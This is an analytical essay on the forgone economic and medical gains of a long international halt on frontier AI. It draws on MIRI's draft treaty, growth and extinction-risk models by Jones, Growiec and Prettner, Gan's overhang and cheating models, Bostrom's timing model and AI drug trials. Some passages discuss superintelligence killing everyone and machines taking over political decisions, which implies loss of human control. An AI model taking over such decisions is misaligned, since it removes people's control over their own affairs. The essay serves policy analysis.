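# Forgone economic gains and the pressure to end a long halt on frontier AI

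## What a long AI halt would forbid and what it would give up

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A halt on frontier AI is an enforced international ban on training systems more capable than a set limit. Most people who propose a halt fear that companies will build artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) before anyone knows how to control it, and that human extinction could follow. Some want the halt to last for decades.

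More capable AI might raise incomes, speed up medical research and create new industries. Countries that halted for that long would go without whatever part of these gains depends on frontier systems. Their governments would have to keep the halt in force through many changes of leadership while the total forgone grew each year. It is uncertain whether forgoing gains that nobody has yet had would create political pressure to end the halt. No country has lived under such a halt, so the evidence is indirect and comes from economic models, political theory, experiments and surveys, short interruptions of AI, the exposure of firms and investors, and the history of bans on other technologies.

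### A draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, which other states would join through persuasion, benefits or sanctions. Scher and colleagues call the numbers in the draft best guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

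The draft limits AI mainly by the amount of computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors approve, with monitoring and only listed techniques |
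| Training a new model with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without oversight |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Running an existing model | Allowed, but larger groups of AI chips must sit in monitored facilities |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP) and would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models, but developers could not train a new general-purpose model on the same scale and could make only modest changes to the old ones.

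A limit on computation would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, and into the design and manufacture of better AI chips. AI chips normally become much more efficient each year, so restricting their development would presumably slow the fall in the cost of running existing models. The two leading governments could also cap chip production at a level that replaces old chips and allows "modest expansion" for approved uses.

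The draft leaves room for new narrow AI systems, which are built for one kind of task, such as drug discovery or driving. It can exempt some of them from the computation limits.

Ordinary users might notice little at first. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a ban, says in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that current chatbots and self-driving cars could stay: "It's just that ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often." But this depends on when the halt begins. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence just by being run. If a halt began after someone had trained a model that could do so, or one that could cause a catastrophe in use, governments would have to control who runs models as well as who trains them. Users would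 then lose tools they already had, which is a different political problem from not getting better ones.

### Why a halt might last decades

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has a years-long record of solving its problems and experts agree that its methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the AI. Nobody can say how long this would take. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they prefer an agreement that permits a long halt, even if leaders later settle for a shorter one. In an earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say the halt should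 last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries".

Some advocates doubt that today's researchers could solve alignment at all, and hope that more intelligent ones could. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page on the book's website, argues that raising human intelligence may be safer than trusting machines that nobody understands, because humans share basic motives and can usually follow one another's thinking. It suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be intelligent enough.

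That plan would take a long time. *FAQ*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for creating such people by genetic means before birth, and grants that the children would need at least 15 or 20 years to grow up before they could help. A reader's comment under *New cause area*, a post on the same subject, allows 20 to 25 years before such a person is an active researcher. The technique also does not exist yet, and a comment under *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, on the forum LessWrong, puts it five to eight years away. These are informal guesses by interested people, but the two comments' estimates add up to roughly 25 to 33 years before the first enhanced researcher starts work. Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but *FAQ* expects that developing a method for adults would also take decades, because each experiment on an adult brain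 would be slow and nobody knows a clear way to produce a large effect.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, is more sceptical of long halts. In a 2026 essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith supports a delay of at least a few years under ideal conditions, but doubts that governments could sustain one for decades. Many actors could develop AI unsafely, a new government might pull its country out, and research into algorithms is hard to police from abroad. Carlsmith adds that enhanced researchers may eventually have to study real AI systems, so the risks of AI research would return then.

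Much of the disagreement over how long a halt should last is about whether AI systems can do alignment research. Carlsmith regards this as a main use of the time a pause would provide. If it works, a few years might be enough. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI systems for this research an irresponsible gamble, since early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might be untrustworthy. Someone who agrees with them will find it hard to name any date by which the halt could end. Supporters of an agreement have not settled the question either. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear which conditions should determine when the limits are relaxed.

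The draft makes it difficult to end the halt early. The United States and China must both consent to loosening the main rules, a requirement that Scher and colleagues expect to protect the agreement from short-term pressure. Any country may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large groups of AI chips, and it could still face sanctions and, as a last resort, military action if it tries to build superintelligence. Domestic pressure to relax the limits would thus have to succeed in both Washington and Beijing, but pressure to leave would have to succeed in only one of them, and the agreement would probably collapse if either country left. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how a halt could survive short-term political change at home, and say it would need to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

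### The price of a halt

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also list giving up the American lead in AI, possible leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the present course of AI development carries a greater risk of that. Barnett and Scher also count slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks of a halt.

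The costs to industry and markets would include losses in the ordinary sense. A company that had built data centres to train ever larger models would own equipment worth less than it paid, and its share price would fall. The missing capabilities are an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. A town that spends its budget on a bridge gives up the school it could have built with the same money, though the school never appears in its accounts as an expense. Most of what the general public would give up in a halt is forgone gains of this kind, benefits that nobody has yet had but that would have come without the halt.

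Forgone gains can be very large without being visible. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. It argues that AI able to replace human labour would come to drive most economic growth, so advocates of a pause could no longer describe it as one exception to their general support for technology. If AI does turn out to matter that much, the comparison gives a good sense of how much might be lost. It also suggests why the politics are hard to predict. Few people in 1880 could have described what they would miss without electric power, so it is not obvious that they would have protested against a pause.

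Arguments about this price often run together three different quantities.

The income gap is how far income in a given year falls short of what it would have been without the halt. If a country would have earned 110 that year but earns 100, the gap is 10.

The accumulated loss is the sum of the yearly shortfalls in income since the halt began. It keeps rising as long as there is any shortfall, even a shrinking one.

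The gain from resuming is the difference between what people could expect from now on if the halt ended today and what they could expect if it continued. It does not include gains already forgone during the halt.

The income gap, the accumulated loss and the prospective gain from resuming can move quite differently. On the first day of a halt, the gap and the loss are both zero, while the prospective gain may already be large. Thirty years later the accumulated loss might be enormous, and ending the halt would recover none of it, because people would already have gone without the goods and medical treatments they missed in those years. The income gap would not close at once either, because developers would have to build the systems they had been forbidden to build, and businesses would need time to put them to use.

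No decision can recover past losses, so only the gain from resuming is a reason to end a halt. Carlsmith applies much the same rule to safety, arguing that the choice to pause or resume should follow the "marginal costs and benefits of ongoing delay". He is responding to advocates who would keep a halt in place until someone had all but proved that AI was safe, but the rule is also a reason to reject a campaigner's demand to end the halt because it has already cost so much.

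Estimates of the gain from resuming must also count the danger that led to the halt, which can make the gain negative. On the book's website, *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* answers the objection that sick people will die waiting for cures. It replies that delay would cost lives, except that superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the same people. For anyone who accepts that forecast, the income gap compares the halt with a world that could not have existed. The reply will not persuade voters who think the danger is small, and there might be many of them after twenty quiet years under a halt. Estimates of the gain therefore depend on beliefs about risk at least as much as on economics.

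Voters may respond more to the other two quantities. The accumulated loss is a single large number that grows every year, and a politician can divide it by the number of households, while the gain from resuming is a forecast about technology that does not exist and whose risk is disputed. If people react to the accumulated loss, pressure to end a halt should build over time, even if the case for ending it gets no stronger. If they react to the gain from resuming, pressure could be strong in the first year and weaken later, for instance if permitted narrow AI began to supply some of the same benefits.

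Several groups might press for an end to the halt, for different reasons. AI developers, chip makers and data-centre operators would lose business they had planned for. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people. Investors, including people who hold AI shares through a pension fund, would lose money on assets they already owned. Local politicians would speak for regions that had counted on data centres or chip plants for jobs and tax revenue. Patients with diseases that stronger AI might help to cure, and their families, would have the most urgent reason to object, though none of them could know which cure the halt had delayed. The general public would probably lose the most in total, but the loss would be spread over everyone and would consist mostly of things they had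 never had.

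## Growth models: how large the lost income could become

How much income the public would give up depends mainly on how much faster the economy would have grown with frontier AI, and small differences in growth become large over decades. Suppose frontier AI would have added g to the yearly growth rate. After T years, the yearly income lost to the halt would be e^(gT) − 1 times the income under the halt. This formula treats growth as continuous, and any growth common to both cases cancels out. If income under the halt stays constant, the total loss over the T years would be [(e^(gT) − 1)/g − T] years of that income.

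| Extra yearly growth forgone | Income gap after 5 years | Income gap after 30 years | Accumulated loss after 5 years | Accumulated loss after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 2.5% | 16% | 0.06 years of income | 2.4 years of income |
| 1 percentage point | 5% | 35% | 0.13 years | 5 years |
| 3 percentage points | 16% | 146% | 0.39 years | 18.7 years |

If frontier AI would have added one percentage point to growth, a household that earns $50,000 a year throughout a thirty-year halt would miss about $250,000. About $6,400 of that loss falls in the first five years and about $79,000 in the last five. At the other two rates, too, the first five years account for 2 to 3% of the thirty-year loss and the last five for about a third. The income gap widens each year, so the total loss at first grows roughly with the square of time.

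Actual losses would probably build up even more slowly, because AI would not have raised growth from the first day of the halt. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, cites research suggesting that growth could slow at first while firms reorganise around AI, much as it did with electricity and information technology. A campaign to end the halt in its early years would therefore have little lost income to point to.

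### Which growth rate is credible

The best-known low estimate, made by the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts it into 0.12 percentage points of extra growth a year. At that rate, the income gap after thirty years would be under 4% and the accumulated loss about half a year's income. Acemoglu assumed that AI makes people 27% more productive at the tasks it helps with, based on studies of call centres and writing tasks published in 2023. Those studies measured early tools, whereas a halt would forgo the improvement in later ones. *The economic alignment problem* also uses a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption could raise world output by 7% over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year.

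*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects the gains if AI models keep improving. In its experiments with consulting, data-analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in frontier models cut the time people needed by 8%. The projection multiplies the share of tasks AI can affect (20%), its average effect on productivity over the coming decade (175%) and labour's share of costs (57%), which gives a 20% rise in productivity over ten years. If models stopped improving, the effect on productivity would stay at its starting value of about 81%, and the same multiplication would give about 9%. Because people could keep using existing models, a halt would forgo roughly half of the projected gain, or a little under one percentage point a year. The projection leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific research, so it could be much too low.

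Expert forecasts fall in a similar range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, covered academic economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

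The survey also included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, and the median AI expert expected 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Economists expected 2% growth if progress was slow. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that 3.5% growth would give the United States a $54.7 trillion economy in 2050, 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion economy it would have with 2.5% growth.

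The slow scenario is the closest the survey comes to a halt, though none of the respondents were forecasting one. The economists' growth forecasts for rapid and slow progress differ by 1.5 percentage points by 2050. Over thirty years, that difference would produce an income gap of 57% and an accumulated loss of nearly eight years of income. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is more than three points above the economists' slow scenario, a larger gap than the one in the bottom row of the table.

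In a world that had adopted a halt, one to three points is probably a better guess for the loss than half a point. Governments would be unlikely to agree to ban a technology that was progressing slowly and showed little promise, so the 14% chance that economists gave, on average, to the rapid scenario being the best description of 2030 is a weak reason to expect a loss as small as the one in the table's top row. Jones similarly argues that AI seems most likely to be dangerous in the same worlds where it could raise living standards enormously.

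Experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to an economy, and some growth models allow for far more than 5%. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, think that growth of 20 to 30% a year is possible. They argue that as long as some essential work needs people, a shortage of people limits what more machines can add, and long-run growth depends on making those people more productive. They put growth in that case at 1.75% a year, based on history. If machines could do all the work in either production or research, not just most of it, the economy could expand as fast as it could build computers and robots. Computing power has historically grown by 20 to 30% a year.

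Under those assumptions, even the early years of a halt would mean a large loss of income. At 20% growth instead of 1.75%, income without the halt would be about 2.5 times its starting level after five years and about 240 times after thirty. But Growiec and Prettner count management and political decisions among the work that machines would have to take over, since slow human decisions would hold everything else back. On their account, the largest forgone gains would come only with the loss of human control that a halt is meant to prevent.

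Explosive growth could also fail because AI research continues to need people, computing power or data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and shows how these needs could break it. But higher output might ease the limits on computing power and data by paying for more of both. Growiec and Prettner assume that enough investment would overcome shortages of energy and hardware.

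Averaging over these possibilities does not help much, because even a 1% chance of a 240-fold income would add more to the average than a certain loss of three percentage points of growth a year. Whether such a small chance should count for that much depends on how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich.

### Weighing growth against extinction

That question decides most of the results in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Jones, a Stanford economist, sets out two small models of an AI that raises growth but might kill everyone. In the simpler one, each further year of using the AI raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as

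δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where c is yearly consumption per person and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by c. In the United States, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, which makes v roughly 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, the AI is worth using at first, because 6% is less than 10%. As people get richer, they value staying alive more highly relative to further consumption, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

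How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra income falls, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and well-being can never rise above a fixed ceiling, however high income gets. People should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all, since 12% is more than 10%.

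Jones admits that these values of δ are "completely made up". The other model does not need them because it calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking to raise growth permanently from 2% to 10%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite income at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

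When γ is 2 or 3, infinite income justifies barely more risk than 10% growth, so a 240-fold income would not justify much more. Medical progress could justify far more risk than any amount of money, because people do not tire of extra years as they do of extra consumption. Jones assumes that AI might halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

Jones also points out that people with low incomes gain more from extra consumption and would be more willing to gamble for it. If that is right, the economic case for ending a halt would look strongest to poor countries and households, which have the least influence over a halt. The model with a one-off risk treats the choice as all or nothing, but *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the option of a pause. After correcting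 an error in the code in August 2025, its author found that the best policy includes a pause under some assumptions.

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter result. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between 1.75% growth with no risk from AI and a fully automated economy that carries some chance of immediate extinction. In their main example, the automated economy grows by 30% a year, the planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year and γ is 1.5. The planner accepts the AI only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. (The paper's text gives 0.0028% at one point, a slip for the 0.0028 in its table.) Faster growth raises this limit only a little, from 0.11% with 5% growth to 0.30% with 40%. The value of γ matters far more, as the limit falls from 45% when γ is 1 to about 0.001% when it is 2.

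The gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes mainly from the value of being alive assumed in each model. Jones's ratio of 6 reflects standard American estimates of the value of a life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a bare subsistence level, and their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption. Putting Jones's ratio of 6 into the same equations raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%, so the exact figure of 0.28% deserves little weight. But in both models, once γ is well above 1, even extremely fast growth justifies only a limited risk.

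A government can't tell from either limit whether resuming would bring a net gain, because people disagree so widely about the danger. Growiec and Prettner list public estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, ranging from under 0.01% to over 95%. Someone at the top of that range would reject resuming in almost every version of these models, while someone at the bottom would accept it in most of them.

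### Why the gain from resuming may rise

The gain from resuming could also grow during the halt. If companies kept installing AI chips that they could not use to train stronger models, they would build up a compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would speed up progress once the halt ended. The longer the halt lasted, the sooner the benefits of frontier AI would arrive after work resumed.

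*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models an AI developer that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger AI and research on safety. Total computing power doubles every six months whether or not the developer pauses, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. After a year's pause, the developer therefore has four times as much computing power and can do research twice as fast. Gan's scenario takes its numbers from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. If the developer pauses for a year at the start, Gan's formula implies that the same work then takes about 11 months, so the pause delays the more capable AI by about five months.

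The formula cannot describe a halt that lasts decades. Ten years of doubling every six months would multiply computing power by a million and shorten the 18 months of development to about a day. The direction of the effect is plausible as long as chips keep accumulating, but nobody knows how large it would be after twenty or thirty years.

Faster progress after a halt may also be more dangerous, and any extra danger counts against the gain from resuming. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it, because the developer spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous stages. This holds only if each advance is no more dangerous when advances come faster. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast transition once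 the agreement ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose model of when to build superintelligence depends largely on lives lost to delay, also lists this kind of "compute overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire.

A growing stock of chips would also strain relations between governments. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models two rival countries, one six months behind the other. If only the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months. If both stop, the visible gap stays the same, but a secret programme launched a year into the pause would close it in 8.6 months, and one launched after two years would close it in 5.7. As the pause goes on, each country has less time to notice cheating and respond, so deterring it takes more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries after about 19 months.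 Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still far short of a halt of several decades.

Gan used illustrative figures for the value each country places on the agreement, so those dates are not forecasts. But the mechanism matters for a long halt, because a government that did not want to end the halt for the sake of growth might still want to leave if it feared that its rival was about to.

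Both papers assume that computing power keeps growing whatever governments and companies do, which Gan acknowledges as a limitation. But companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, and governments could restrict the supply, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. If total computing power stayed constant, research would restart at about the speed it had when it stopped, and the overhang would not form. If too few chips were made to replace old ones, or researchers retired without training successors, research would restart more slowly than that, and the gain from resuming might shrink.

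Capping chip production has political drawbacks, however. It would reduce chip makers' sales from the start and limit how widely people could use existing models. Governments would be accepting a larger loss of income during the halt so that the gain from resuming development would not grow.

### What the models leave out

Jones notes that the models in *The A.I. Dilemma* leave out safety research, and that it may be best to delay using AI until research has made it less dangerous, as supporters of a halt propose. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a set of lecture slides, draws on a later paper about how much to spend on reducing the risk. The earlier models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse and would accept less of it than the models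 allow.

The larger omission is politics. A benevolent planner faces no elections or lobbyists. Growiec and Prettner themselves expect that the real decision would fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk. Gan assumes that AI developers obey the rules and treats each country as a single decision-maker, so the model has no opposition party that could campaign on leaving the agreement.

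The models also provide little information about who would receive the extra income. If most of it went to the owners of AI companies, a typical household would lose much less from a halt than the table at the start of this section suggests, and those owners would have a stronger reason to fight the halt. Some workers would benefit from it. The experts who forecast faster growth under rapid AI progress also expected AI to eliminate about ten million American jobs by 2050.

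Nobody living under a halt could observe the income gap. Voters would see only their own economy's growth, which depends on much besides AI. Growiec and Prettner warn that even 1.75% growth a year may be optimistic without transformative AI, because populations are ageing and new ideas are getting harder to find. Voters might therefore blame the halt for stagnation it had not caused, or fail to notice even a large gap if the economy did well for other reasons.

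## Medical advances: models of lives lost to delay and the record of patient campaigns

In Jones's models, halving the death rate justified accepting far more risk than any amount of money did. Longer life is also easier to picture than an extra percentage point of growth. About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, nearly 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year halt. Frontier AI could have prevented only some of those deaths, and nobody knows how many.

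### How long to wait for a dangerous cure

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. The simplest version of the model offers two choices, to build it now or never. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If it works, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

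(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

A more useful version lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of extinction at launch, but some people die who would have lived to benefit. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year before launch (one in 40) and lets the extinction risk fall by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

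(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the continuous rate at which the extinction risk falls. Beyond that point, ordinary deaths during a further delay would cost more years of life than the extra safety would save. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. People who face a 20% risk should then wait eight months, and people who face a 50% risk should wait about nine years.

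Bostrom also tries discounting future years of life by 3% a year. This makes the distant centuries of a very long life count for less, so there is less reason to hurry. The table shows some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without discounting.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Discount rate | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
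|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| None | 3% | No delay | No delay | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | 0% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 1% | 3% | No delay | No delay | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 0% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 10% | 3% | No delay | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 0% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
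| 50% | 3% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Most of the model's delays are short, but they run to decades when the initial risk is high and safety research is slow. Many supporters of a long halt believe both conditions hold. Someone who accepts their view of the danger could use the model, with discounting, to defend a 76-year halt.

If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the 76-year delay falls to 27 years, and people who face a 50% risk should not wait at all. Bostrom then adds some aversion to gambling with years of life, which raises the first delay to 32 years and the second from zero to 4.4 years. He takes his value of γ for this aversion, 0.26, from studies in health economics. It is well below the values of 1 to 3 in Jones's models, where γ describes attitudes to consumption rather than to length of life.

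Bostrom favours a short, late pause. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the dangerous system itself to study, so he suggests developing that system quickly and pausing before wide use. In eight scenarios built on this idea, the best pause ranges from none to about six years. A ban on training such systems would prevent this faster research, because researchers would have none to study.

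### Who gains most from haste

People with little time left should accept more risk than the average person. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with eight years to live does best if superintelligence is launched as soon as the extinction risk falls below 54%. For someone with sixty years to live, the threshold is 13%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than comfortable, secure people. They have less to lose, and the old and the sick cannot wait for the risk to fall. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner.

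Old people may also want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom thinks younger people's wish to save their parents and grandparents roughly cancels this out. He rejects the idea that people stop valuing extra years once they have had a full life, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

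The old and the sick may still not get their way. Bostrom lists among the dangers of a pause the possibility that it becomes a permanent ban. He suggests this could happen if the people who decide are always neither very old nor very sick. They may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then other people in the same position will have replaced them.

### Objections to the model

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the early years of a halt. The 170,000 daily deaths amount to about 0.75% of the world's population a year, the rate Carlsmith uses. Both rates are compatible with 40 years of remaining life, because most people are still young or middle-aged and will face a much higher risk of death later. With 0.75% in Bostrom's formula, the eight-month delay in the table becomes about eleven years. That is probably too long, since the death rate among people alive today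 would rise as they aged, but the short delays in the table depend partly on a simplification that overstates early deaths.

Carlsmith considers delay worthwhile for people now alive as long as each year of it cuts the risk from AI by more than their yearly risk of dying, which is a little under one percentage point. For civilisation as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, so a cut of 0.1 percentage points a year would be enough. He thinks researchers could easily manage cuts of this size, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

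The lower threshold applies to anyone who cares mainly about future generations, whom Bostrom deliberately leaves out. Carlsmith says that ignoring them would be "a morally glaring omission". The mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same criticism in *Full speed ahead!* and adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. The patient in Bostrom's analogy chooses whether to have the operation, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who had not agreed to it. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

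In a comment under the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view, not endorsing it as the whole truth. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about living citizens than about everyone who might ever exist. Another commenter answered that governments do plan for people not yet born, for example when regulating nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would regard human extinction as a catastrophe even if nobody now alive suffered from it.

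The politics of a halt depend mostly on what living people want. Häggström guesses that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in order to live to 1,000. If he is right, few voters would feel that a halt had taken 1,360 years of life from them. They would be more likely to resent the lack of something ordinary, such as a treatment for a parent's dementia.

### How fast the cures would come

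Bostrom's model assumes that death rates drop as soon as superintelligence is successfully developed. He is more cautious about AI systems just short of that level, and points out that new medicines must go through long trials and then take more time to reach most of the world.

Drug development can take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Few AI-discovered drugs had reached human trials by July 2026. Those that had were more likely than other drugs to pass the first phase, which mainly tests safety, but that advantage may not last into later phases. One candidate for the nerve disease ALS, from Verge Genomics, failed to get beyond an early trial.

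By November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can be sold, had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Three candidates had entered or completed phase 3, the large trials that normally come before approval.

| Drug and condition | Role of AI | Stage in November 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
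| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Machine learning combined with physics-based simulation | Phase 3 finished, FDA reviewing it | FDA decision in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib, for a lung-scarring disease | Generative AI found both the biological target and the molecule | Phase 3, about 320 patients in China | Main results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895, for severe asthma | AI optimised the antibody | Phase 3, two trials of 786 people each | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

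Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, with a decision due in mid-March according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its discoverers identified the compound in 2020, so reaching a decision will have taken about seven years, even though the drug worked very well. In its two main trials, around 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. The head of research at Nimbus, which discovered it, doesn't want to call it the first AI drug.

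Rentosertib is a better example of what AI can contribute, because a lead investigator says nobody had previously linked its target to the disease. In a twelve-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Phase 3 began in September 2026, and each patient will take the drug for a year. If all goes well, the investigator expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 began.

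Faster drug discovery does not shorten a trial that treats patients for a year. AI would help more by choosing better drugs. The AIAIAI.FYI tracker cites FDA success rates of about 70% in phase 1, 33% in phase 2 and 25 to 30% in phase 3, which imply that only 6 or 7% of drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Stronger AI might raise that share considerably. The current candidates cannot show whether it would, because companies designed them with tools much weaker than the frontier AI of late 2026.

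A delay between discovery and treatment hardly affects Bostrom's average. If treatments took 15 years to arrive after a successful launch, the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall only from 97% to 96%, because the potential gain of 1,400 years is so large. But the delay matters a great deal to the people with the most reason to hurry. At a constant death rate, someone with a life expectancy of eight years has about a 15% chance of surviving that long.

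It also means that the medical harm from a halt would be hard to see at first. If a halt began in 2027, companies would keep testing drugs they had already discovered, and patients might receive new AI-discovered medicines well into the 2030s. Developers could also use permitted narrow AI to discover more. Bostrom notes that a breakthrough against ageing from such systems, or from medicine without AI, would justify a much longer wait for superintelligence, but he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

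### AIDS activists and the FDA

A halt could cause many patients' deaths without leading patients to organise against it. Economists complained about slow drug approval long before patients marched against it. In 1973 Sam Peltzman argued that a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Officials had little reason to act on such estimates. Victims of a dangerous drug can blame the officials who approved it, but people who die for lack of a drug still under review usually don't know it exists.

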